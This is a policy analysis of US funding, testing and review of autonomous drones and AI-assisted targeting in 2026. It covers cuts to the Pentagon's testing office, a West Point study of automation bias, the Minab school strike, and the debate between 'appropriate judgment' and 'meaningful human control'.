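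In November Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving some of the drone money into the regular budget. The committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of their draft, lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG. In the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Republicans argued that companies need steady yearly funding before they will invest in new production. They also pointed out that the Pentagon had committed only half the money from the previous reconciliation act almost a year after it passed. The Pentagon's budget chief had praised reconciliation for giving the department more freedom over when to spend, which it had apparently used to spend slowly.

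That same month Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). By early December the effort appeared to have no way forward, Defense Daily reported in *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Congress also faced a shutdown deadline of 11 December and a growing risk that it would fund the Pentagon for the whole year through stopgap bills, which normally hold programs near their previous year's level.

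| Possible outcome for fiscal 2027 | DAWG's budget | Multiple of fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Year-long stopgap with no exception for DAWG | About $0.2 billion | 1 |
| House appropriators' bill | $1 billion | 4 |
| Senate Republican appropriators' draft | $3 billion, or $4 billion if it comes on top of the original $1 billion | 13 to 18 |
| The Pentagon's full request | $54.6 billion | About 240 |

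The two middle outcomes would still mean very fast growth for one office. Drone spending might also shrink less than these figures suggest, because Michael said in June that the department could give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones. But he said of losing the reconciliation money, "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

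Even so, a small budget can buy a lot of drones. In December 2025 the Army said $1 billion would pay for about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). At that price, roughly $2,900 each, the Senate draft's $3 billion would buy about a million. Hegseth expected "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", and millions in later years. However, soldiers fly many of the cheapest drones by remote control, and those need no senior review.

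The full request also included less spending on autonomy than its size suggests. Only $16.9 billion was for buying uncrewed systems and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". The rest was for defending against drones, logistics, staff, and supporting systems. Collaborative autonomy, one of the smallest items, probably creates the most difficult work for reviewers.

### The new commands

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would change who buys and tests these weapons. A combatant command, such as Central Command, normally fights with equipment that the armed services buy. Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities", including the power to buy and deploy autonomous systems itself. The team designing it, Project Agincourt, has until October 2027 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Owen West, the team's chief executive, took leave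 from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Vincent notes that creating such a command requires a law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already put its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, in its June draft of the NDAA. A committee staffer said that Ukraine's separate drone service had partly inspired it, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Senator Tim Kaine, who supported the provision, called it "permissive, not mandatory", and the committee wrote in its summary that it works by "permitting" the command, although the Arms Control Association described it as a mandate. By December, support in the NDAA for the Pentagon's command looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks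 Tenuous*.

Another staffer said the Senate's command would have "special kinds of test and evaluation authorities". That could help reviewers a good deal, because the Army, Navy and Air Force might now each test the same drone and keep separate results, whereas one command could test it once and collect every failure in one place. But the command would be judging weapons it badly wanted for its own operations, so an independent tester would need to check its results.

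### How 10 drones become 260 versions

Officials approve a type of weapon, so neither command would cause more senior reviews by ordering more copies, but new designs and new software do create work. Suppose the Pentagon has 10 types of autonomous drone, none exempt from senior review, and each gets new software every two weeks. That would be 26 versions of each drone a year, or 260 in total.

The numbers in this example are invented. So are the assumptions that one version in 20 changes a drone enough to need new senior approval and that one drone in 1,000 attacks the wrong target.

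| | 1,000 drones bought and used | 100,000 drones bought and used |
|---|---|---|
| Types of drone | 10 | 10 |
| Software versions a year | 260 | 260 |
| Senior reviews of updates a year | 13 | 13 |
| Attacks on the wrong target | 1 | 100 |

Buying a hundred times as many drones of the same version requires no additional reviews, but it multiplies the harm from any fault the reviewers miss. An official who approves 100,000 drones should want much stronger evidence than one who approves 1,000. The directive doesn't require more evidence for larger orders.

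Three busy officials could probably manage thirteen senior reviews a year, about one a month, with enough staff. Keeping up with the testing would be harder. If a limited retest of the safety features takes a team three working days, retesting 260 versions would take 780 working days, more than three teams could complete in a year. A realistic trial with jamming and decoys might take three weeks. Running one for every version would require more than 16 teams, and each team would still be testing one version when the maker released the next.

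The department could accept new software only once a quarter, which would reduce the number of versions from 260 a year to 40. Troops would then sometimes fly drones with software three months old, which could be a serious problem against an enemy that had changed its jamming the week before. Testers could also run each new version on recorded video overnight and save the test range for updates that behaved differently, but a recording can't show how an enemy would react to the drone.

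With 50 types instead of 10, the Pentagon would have 1,300 versions a year and 65 senior reviews of updates, more than one a week.

### Few public figures on reviews and waivers

FedScoop (2022) reported that no part of the department had triggered the full senior review by 2022, though Horowitz still thought the policy had established a commitment to human judgment. He may be right, but his assessment doesn't show how long a review takes.

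Outsiders know much less about reviews since 2022. The department says so little about individual weapons that it is hard to tell from the public record how many it has approved since then, or how often a deputy secretary has waived the review.

Congress probably knows more than the public about these reviews. If the Pentagon delivered its first yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons on time, the Armed Services Committee had lists of approvals and waivers almost five months before Ernst told Michael that policy "probably" lagged. She may not have been free to cite them.

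The next report is due at the end of December 2026. The law doesn't require the lists to show how long each review took, but staff could compare the two reports. A weapon listed as "under review" in both would have waited about a year, which would be early evidence of a backlog. A long list of waivers would suggest that the department was avoiding a backlog by skipping reviews.

### The testing office after the cuts

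Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The armed services' own testers do much of the hands-on work. DOT&E sets policy, oversees tests of major weapons and reports independently to the defense secretary and Congress.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end all contractor support within seven days. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

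*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Some accounts start from 126 authorized posts, which makes the cut look larger. The recovery was uneven, with the group that oversees land weapons going from 19 posts to 5 and the group for air weapons from 14 to 6. These two groups would probably oversee many of the armed drones.

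The office's workload also fell, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. But its posts fell more sharply, from 89 to 45, so the number of programs per post rose by roughly 30 percent, from about three to nearly four. That increase understates the effect of the cuts, because the office also lost expertise. Officers told GAO that they had received more programs, programs in fields they didn't know well, or both.

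One of the gaps was in electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The gap is especially bad for autonomous drones, since jamming is a main reason for making them autonomous. A drone that performs well on a quiet test range may behave quite differently when an enemy falsifies its position signal.

Some programs left the list for reasons other than the cuts. They had finished testing, merged or ended, or DOT&E had judged that it no longer needed to watch them. GAO credited the reorganization with streamlining some processes but concluded that the office had less capacity and that the risk of undetected faults had grown. It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a fault.

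The limited oversight of rapid purchasing programs gives the senators' argument more support. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E's officers told GAO they feared that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. Cheap drones are well suited to fast purchasing, and if DOT&E doesn't oversee a drone program, the service that wants the drone plans much of the testing.

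The office's budget has shrunk along with its staff. Sen. Elizabeth Warren and Rep. Donald Norcross wrote in a letter that the 2025 reorganization cut the budget by almost 80 percent (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request proposes a two-thirds cut, as Responsible Statecraft also reported. The two cuts may overlap, so compounding them could overstate the loss. The proposed cut is hard to reconcile with the fiscal 2026 defense act, which requires each budget request to give the office enough money for its duties. The Senate's draft NDAA would add to those duties.

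Hegseth has defended the general approach. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", he said in November 2025. In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops get useful weapons sooner. That trade is sensible when a failed purchase only wastes money, as it would if the Army bought 10,000 drones with weak batteries. It works less well for target recognition. If testers don't discover that a drone confuses ambulances with troop carriers, its users will discover it during an attack, and the acquisition risk becomes an operational risk.

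#### Testing AI in particular

GAO's audit covers weapons of every kind and doesn't measure how well the Pentagon tests AI. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* calls for "significant and sustained investments" in testing infrastructure to keep up with advances in AI, software and several other fields. DOT&E made this request while losing most of its budget, so it presumably didn't expect to keep up easily.

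The Pentagon's testing policies are also poorly suited to software that changes every two weeks. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, including testing in repeated cycles and using "digital twins", computer models that engineers keep matched to the real weapon. With a good digital twin, testers could run each of the 260 versions through thousands of simulated attacks and flight-test only the doubtful ones. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The seven included the recommendation on repeated testing, but GAO still listed it as open in March 2026. Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the department had not yet addressed any of the 13.

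The public has lost one of the few ways to learn that a weapon has failed a test. By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable for future reports, though foreign governments have presumably kept copies of the old ones.

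### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The department has tried to solve the problem by making approvals quicker. Its most detailed attempt is the counter-drone memo of late September, *Accelerating Employment of Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems to Protect American Airspace Sovereignty*. In a corrected copy issued on 5 November, Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

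Unidentified drones are already flying over American bases, which is a strong reason to hurry. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) visited 10 installations and activities where this had happened. Some incursions reportedly involved coordinated groups of drones that stayed in the air for a long time. Hegseth wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions".

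Much of the memo also deals with delays that have little to do with whether a weapon works. It orders a single process for authorizing tested systems to operate, which should take days or weeks instead of months, and a faster way to obtain radio frequencies. The services must share completed legal reviews. The rule against repeating safety reviews is also sensible, because if four services want the same jammer to protect their bases, one review is probably as good as four. According to the department's release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memo doesn't authorize compromising public or troop safety.

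The same rules would help less with the 10 autonomous drones. With a new version of each type every 14 days, lawyers who took the usual 10 days to review one version would have only four days before the next. The rule against repeat safety reviews would spare both the lawyers and the safety reviewers many of the 260 versions, but only if somebody could tell which updates create a new risk.

An engineer can often tell whether a change to ordinary software is safe by reading it, but usually nobody can do this with a retrained recognition model. New training pictures might teach a drone to spot rocket launchers under snow and also make it slightly more likely to attack snowplows. The makers would have to test the new version to find out whether it was safe to skip the review, so a rule exempting safe changes from review would greatly reduce paperwork but not testing.

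The corrected copy may also add to the memo's pressure to approve. The services now send their completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force that collects reports of delays and denials. The earlier version named a deputy general counsel, who would help coordinate fielding reviews. The change may only reflect a reorganization, but a lawyer who needs three more weeks to examine an unusual weapon must now request them under a system that records the delay as a danger to the troops.

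At the Army conference in October, Hegseth told officials, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away", and urged them to look for rules and directives the department could change without new legislation. Directive 3000.09 is one such directive. Shortening its checklist would let the Pentagon approve more weapons with its current testers, but it wouldn't help those testers find faults any sooner.

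## Whether human judgment survives faster targeting

If testers miss a fault in targeting software, the last person who can catch it is usually the one who approves the attack. Hegseth pointed to human control when he defended the military's use of AI before the Senate Armed Services Committee. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he said, according to ABC17 News, adding that AI "is not making lethal decisions". Even if a person approves every strike, that doesn't show how much thought goes into each approval. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate.

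### Sixty proposals in an hour

Suppose targeting software sends an officer 60 proposals in an hour, which leaves one minute for each, and 5 percent of them, or three, are wrong. The officer makes every decision, but the number of wrong targets approved depends on how many of the mistakes the officer catches. An officer who catches 90 percent will approve 0.3 wrong targets an hour, or three or four in a 12-hour shift. One who catches 30 percent will approve 2.1 an hour, or about 25 in a shift.

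| Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals an hour | Wrong targets struck an hour if the officer catches 90 percent | Wrong targets struck an hour if the officer catches 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 1 percent | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Better software makes fewer mistakes, but it may also make the officer less careful. In the table, a careless officer with the better software approves more wrong targets (0.42 an hour) than a careful officer with software that is wrong five times as often (0.3). This is plausible because people tend to rely too heavily on machines, which psychologists call "automation bias". A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy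 varied.

The officer can also reject good proposals by mistake. Rejecting 10 percent of the 57 good ones would leave nearly six enemy rocket launchers free to fire.

Supervising many weapons at once is harder than working through a list of targets, because alerts can overlap. If one operator watches 12 drones and each finds a target about every ten minutes, an alert arrives every 50 seconds on average. If alerts come at random and each takes 20 seconds to check, another will arrive during the check about a third of the time. When the drones need approval to attack, the overlap only causes a delay, but if they attack unless the operator stops them, some attacks will go ahead before the operator has looked. The directive doesn't limit how many weapons one person may supervise.

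### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn and Horowitz, who had earlier defended the directive's approach, worked with Samotin to produce what they call the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had some university education.

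Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's from the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds they did ten scored ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and parts of the aircraft obscured. They answered, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was right.

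Kahn and colleagues' main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and practice scores, they estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in about 8.3 percent of cases and civilians in 18.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, don't overlap.

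Across the experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested (8.5 percent) as for one still in testing (4.6 percent), while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible as long as the description is accurate. If the Pentagon's shrunken testing office passes a bad model, officers who do the same will trust it more than they should.

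The 8.3 percent figure appears to count only cadets who switched to the AI's wrong answer. It leaves out any who had already made the same mistake, so it doesn't show that cadets caught the other 91.7 percent of the AI's mistakes. During practice, without time pressure, cadets got 77 percent of the aircraft right. If they did equally well in the easier scored rounds, they would have caught about 69 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations and let about 31 percent stand. At that rate, the officer with 60 proposals would approve roughly one wrong strike an hour.

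A similar problem affects the paper's figures on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject good machine advice. The paper reports that both groups did this in about 45 percent of trials, but judging by the counts, that figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

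The test differed from combat in several ways. The AI gave bad advice about half the time, so participants had many chances to notice that it was unreliable, whereas an officer using good software might go an hour without seeing a mistake. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, but an analyst using Maven first sees a box around a possible target and then decides whether to confirm it.

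The picture in an easy round contained everything a cadet needed, but a picture of a building often doesn't show who is inside. The test took about 12 minutes and put no lives at risk, so it couldn't measure the effects of fear or a long shift. The cadets were students who volunteered for a little course credit, and officers with years of targeting experience might do better or worse. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower error rate, but say they can't prove it.

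### The warning that staff expected from Maven

The experiment measured what happens when a machine gives bad advice. It couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The strike on the school in Minab may have involved this kind of error.

The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, but Bloomberg described it in September, citing anonymous officials. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarizes Bloomberg's report, some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Staff had spent hours preparing and checking lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but they did much of that work in minutes before the attack on Iran.

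An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Palantir said that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may be true, but it means some of Maven's users were relying on a check that Palantir says was never its responsibility.

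These accounts don't show that AI chose the school by itself, and an officer working slowly from the same outdated database could have approved the same target. But satellite images showed a playground, sports markings and a wall between the school and the base, and someone with an hour to study the images would have had a good chance of noticing them.

### Testimony on the approval button

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but doesn't write laws, discussed military AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, none of them from the Pentagon.

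The hearing opened with a story from Iraq, retold in Military Times. In 2004 an Army squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered the soldiers to hold fire. The men were a groom's brothers celebrating his wedding.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the software. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognize a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm. She proposed testing under realistic time pressure and checking whether operators can really interrupt the system. That would mean testing the officer together with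 the software. In the example of 60 proposals, testing the software alone could reveal the 5 percent error rate but not the share of errors the officer catches.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that AI can speed up a strike so much that it is difficult to tell afterwards whether a person exercised meaningful discernment. Timing records would help somewhat. If an officer approved 20 strikes at five-second intervals, it would be hard to argue that each got careful thought, but a one-minute gap could mean that the officer either studied the target closely or was distracted. Klasing wanted the Pentagon to state in its yearly civilian casualty reports whether AI was involved, which the law doesn't specifically require.

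Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, thought that people pay too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether the system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. A small change in the inputs to statistical AI can greatly change its outputs. For example, a new shadow across a truck might cause the system to label it a rocket launcher on the officer's screen. An experienced officer learns to expect the mistakes human analysts make, but that experience may be less useful against mistakes that no human would make.

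Chapa also said it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation, which would limit the value of the target-selection records the Senate bill requires.

The reported testimony included no measured rate of human error, so it is better evidence of how judgment could fail than of how often it does. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked whether the Pentagon was collecting the data and verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

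### The inspector general's findings

The Pentagon had been building a program to do some of this checking. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm contained 133 actions under 11 objectives and was due for completion by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the department had not fully met any of the objectives by that deadline.

By February 2025, before its progress stopped, the department had mostly completed seven of the program's objectives and partly completed the other four. That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the program's main center. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials throughout the department acted as though he had. The steering committee hadn't met since December 2024, many of the program's staff had left or taken other jobs, and the Army had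 stopped funding a database of civilian-harm incidents that was months from its first use.

The Army also stopped paying for instructors who taught "red teams", independent groups that challenge a plan's assumptions, partly to prevent the military from misidentifying targets. Good red teams would directly counter automation bias, because their job is to question the proposal on the screen. Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the inspector general that cutting the program made civilian casualties and failed strikes more likely.

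The inspector general only partly blamed the cuts. Hiring was slow from the start, and the steering committee didn't assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. The evaluation didn't examine how officers use AI.

The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security went further and wrote that the Pentagon is breaking the law. The Intercept (2026) reported that the former head of harm assessments at the program's center called the Inspector General's evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law.

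In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be useful in a war with China, where everything would be faster and larger. His concern is reasonable, since no small civilian-harm team could study each of the 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day against Iran. But such a team could have started with the targets closest to homes and schools. Zee News reported that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

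### The case for faster machines

AI might make targeting more accurate as well as faster. Feldstein told the Lantos commission that it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, which could have saved the school in Minab. Palantir has since enabled Maven to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. It has already found some, according to a person familiar with the matter.

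If a second program caught 80 percent of the three bad proposals an hour, only 0.6 would reach the officer. An officer who caught just 30 percent of those would approve 0.42 wrong targets an hour, compared with 2.1 without the extra check. This works only if the second program doesn't share the first one's faults, such as an outdated database. The benefit would also shrink if officers relaxed because they knew about the second check.

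People can also do harm by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Giving the crew more authority over the ship's Aegis system wouldn't have helped. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Some defenses, such as a ship's guns firing at incoming missiles, have to act faster than a person can. Even critics of military AI accept much of this. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), acknowledges a serious case for autonomy because AI can process information at a speed and scale no human team can match.

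But that argument is strongest when the enemy determines how quickly a decision must be made. The ship has to respond before the missile hits. The buildings in Minab had stood in the same place for years, so the hurry there came from the American plan to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. A mobile rocket launcher falls between these two cases because it may drive off within ten minutes.

The main opposing argument is that commanders can exercise judgment beforehand. Instead of spending an hour on 60 proposals, an officer could use it to study one stretch of desert and confirm that no civilians are there, then let drones attack only rocket launchers in that area for the next two hours. If the area really is empty, most of the software's mistakes will do no more than waste a drone. The directive already requires attacks to stay within the intended time and area.

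Decisions made before an operation can matter more than the final approval of a strike. According to early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that generated lists of suspected fighters in Gaza, operators had only seconds to consider each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and attribute the program's results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. Feldstein made a similar point about commanders who decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable. If they choose badly, careful approvals later won't fix the problem. Mysyshyn gave the example of a system built on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, an error that AI wouldn't correct.

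Prior judgment works less well where the situation can change or where people's intentions matter. A rule that allowed attacks on anyone firing a machine gun from a car would have seemed reasonable in Kirkuk in 2004, but following it would have killed the groom's brothers. ARI also warns that trained software isn't reliably predictable in conditions unlike those it was trained on, and that proposals now extend autonomous targeting to cities. The argument is therefore convincing for ships, open sea and empty desert, but much weaker for city streets.

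### "Appropriate judgment" and "meaningful control"

Human Rights Watch thinks the American standard is too weak and that only meaningful human control over the use of force is enough. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until there are adequate rules. The moratorium would rule out much of what Maven does, even when an officer spends an hour on a single proposal.

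Campaigners generally use "meaningful human control" to mean that a person understands the weapon and its surroundings, has time to think, and can intervene, and that the weapon operates predictably within limits on time and area. By that definition, an officer with one minute per target might control an attack on a launcher in clear view, but probably not one on a building whose use may have changed.

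American officials have declined to adopt the term "meaningful human control" mainly because of the word "control". In an August 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, the US government argued that focusing on control would obscure the real problem of ensuring that weapons do what commanders and operators intend. In the American view, judgment includes earlier decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require anyone to steer it by hand. A homing missile that nobody can recall after launch may carry out its commander's intention better than a drone flown remotely by an exhausted pilot.

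This is a fair objection to a narrow idea of control, but the campaigners' definition already includes limits that a commander sets beforehand. The two sides differ more over whether there should be a minimum level of human control. A requirement for "meaningful" control makes some attacks unacceptable however useful they would be, while the "appropriate" level of judgment depends on the circumstances, including the speed of the war. The Pentagon could decide that a minute per target is appropriate this year and ten seconds next year without amending Directive 3000.09.

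Replacing "appropriate" with "meaningful" wouldn't solve this by itself. ARI (2026) complained to the armed services committees that the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, but "meaningful" is just as vague without a definition. The House bill from Beyer, Barrett and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, seems to treat the terms as compatible. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) uses "meaningful human oversight" in one sentence and "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the next.

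Human Rights Watch also joined Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition in asking governments to open treaty negotiations at a UN weapons conference that began in Geneva on 16 November, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argued in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that a treaty can work even if major military powers object, because the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions created norms that such powers eventually follow. The United States joined neither treaty, so a new one might affect how its allies use autonomous weapons long before it affected the Pentagon.
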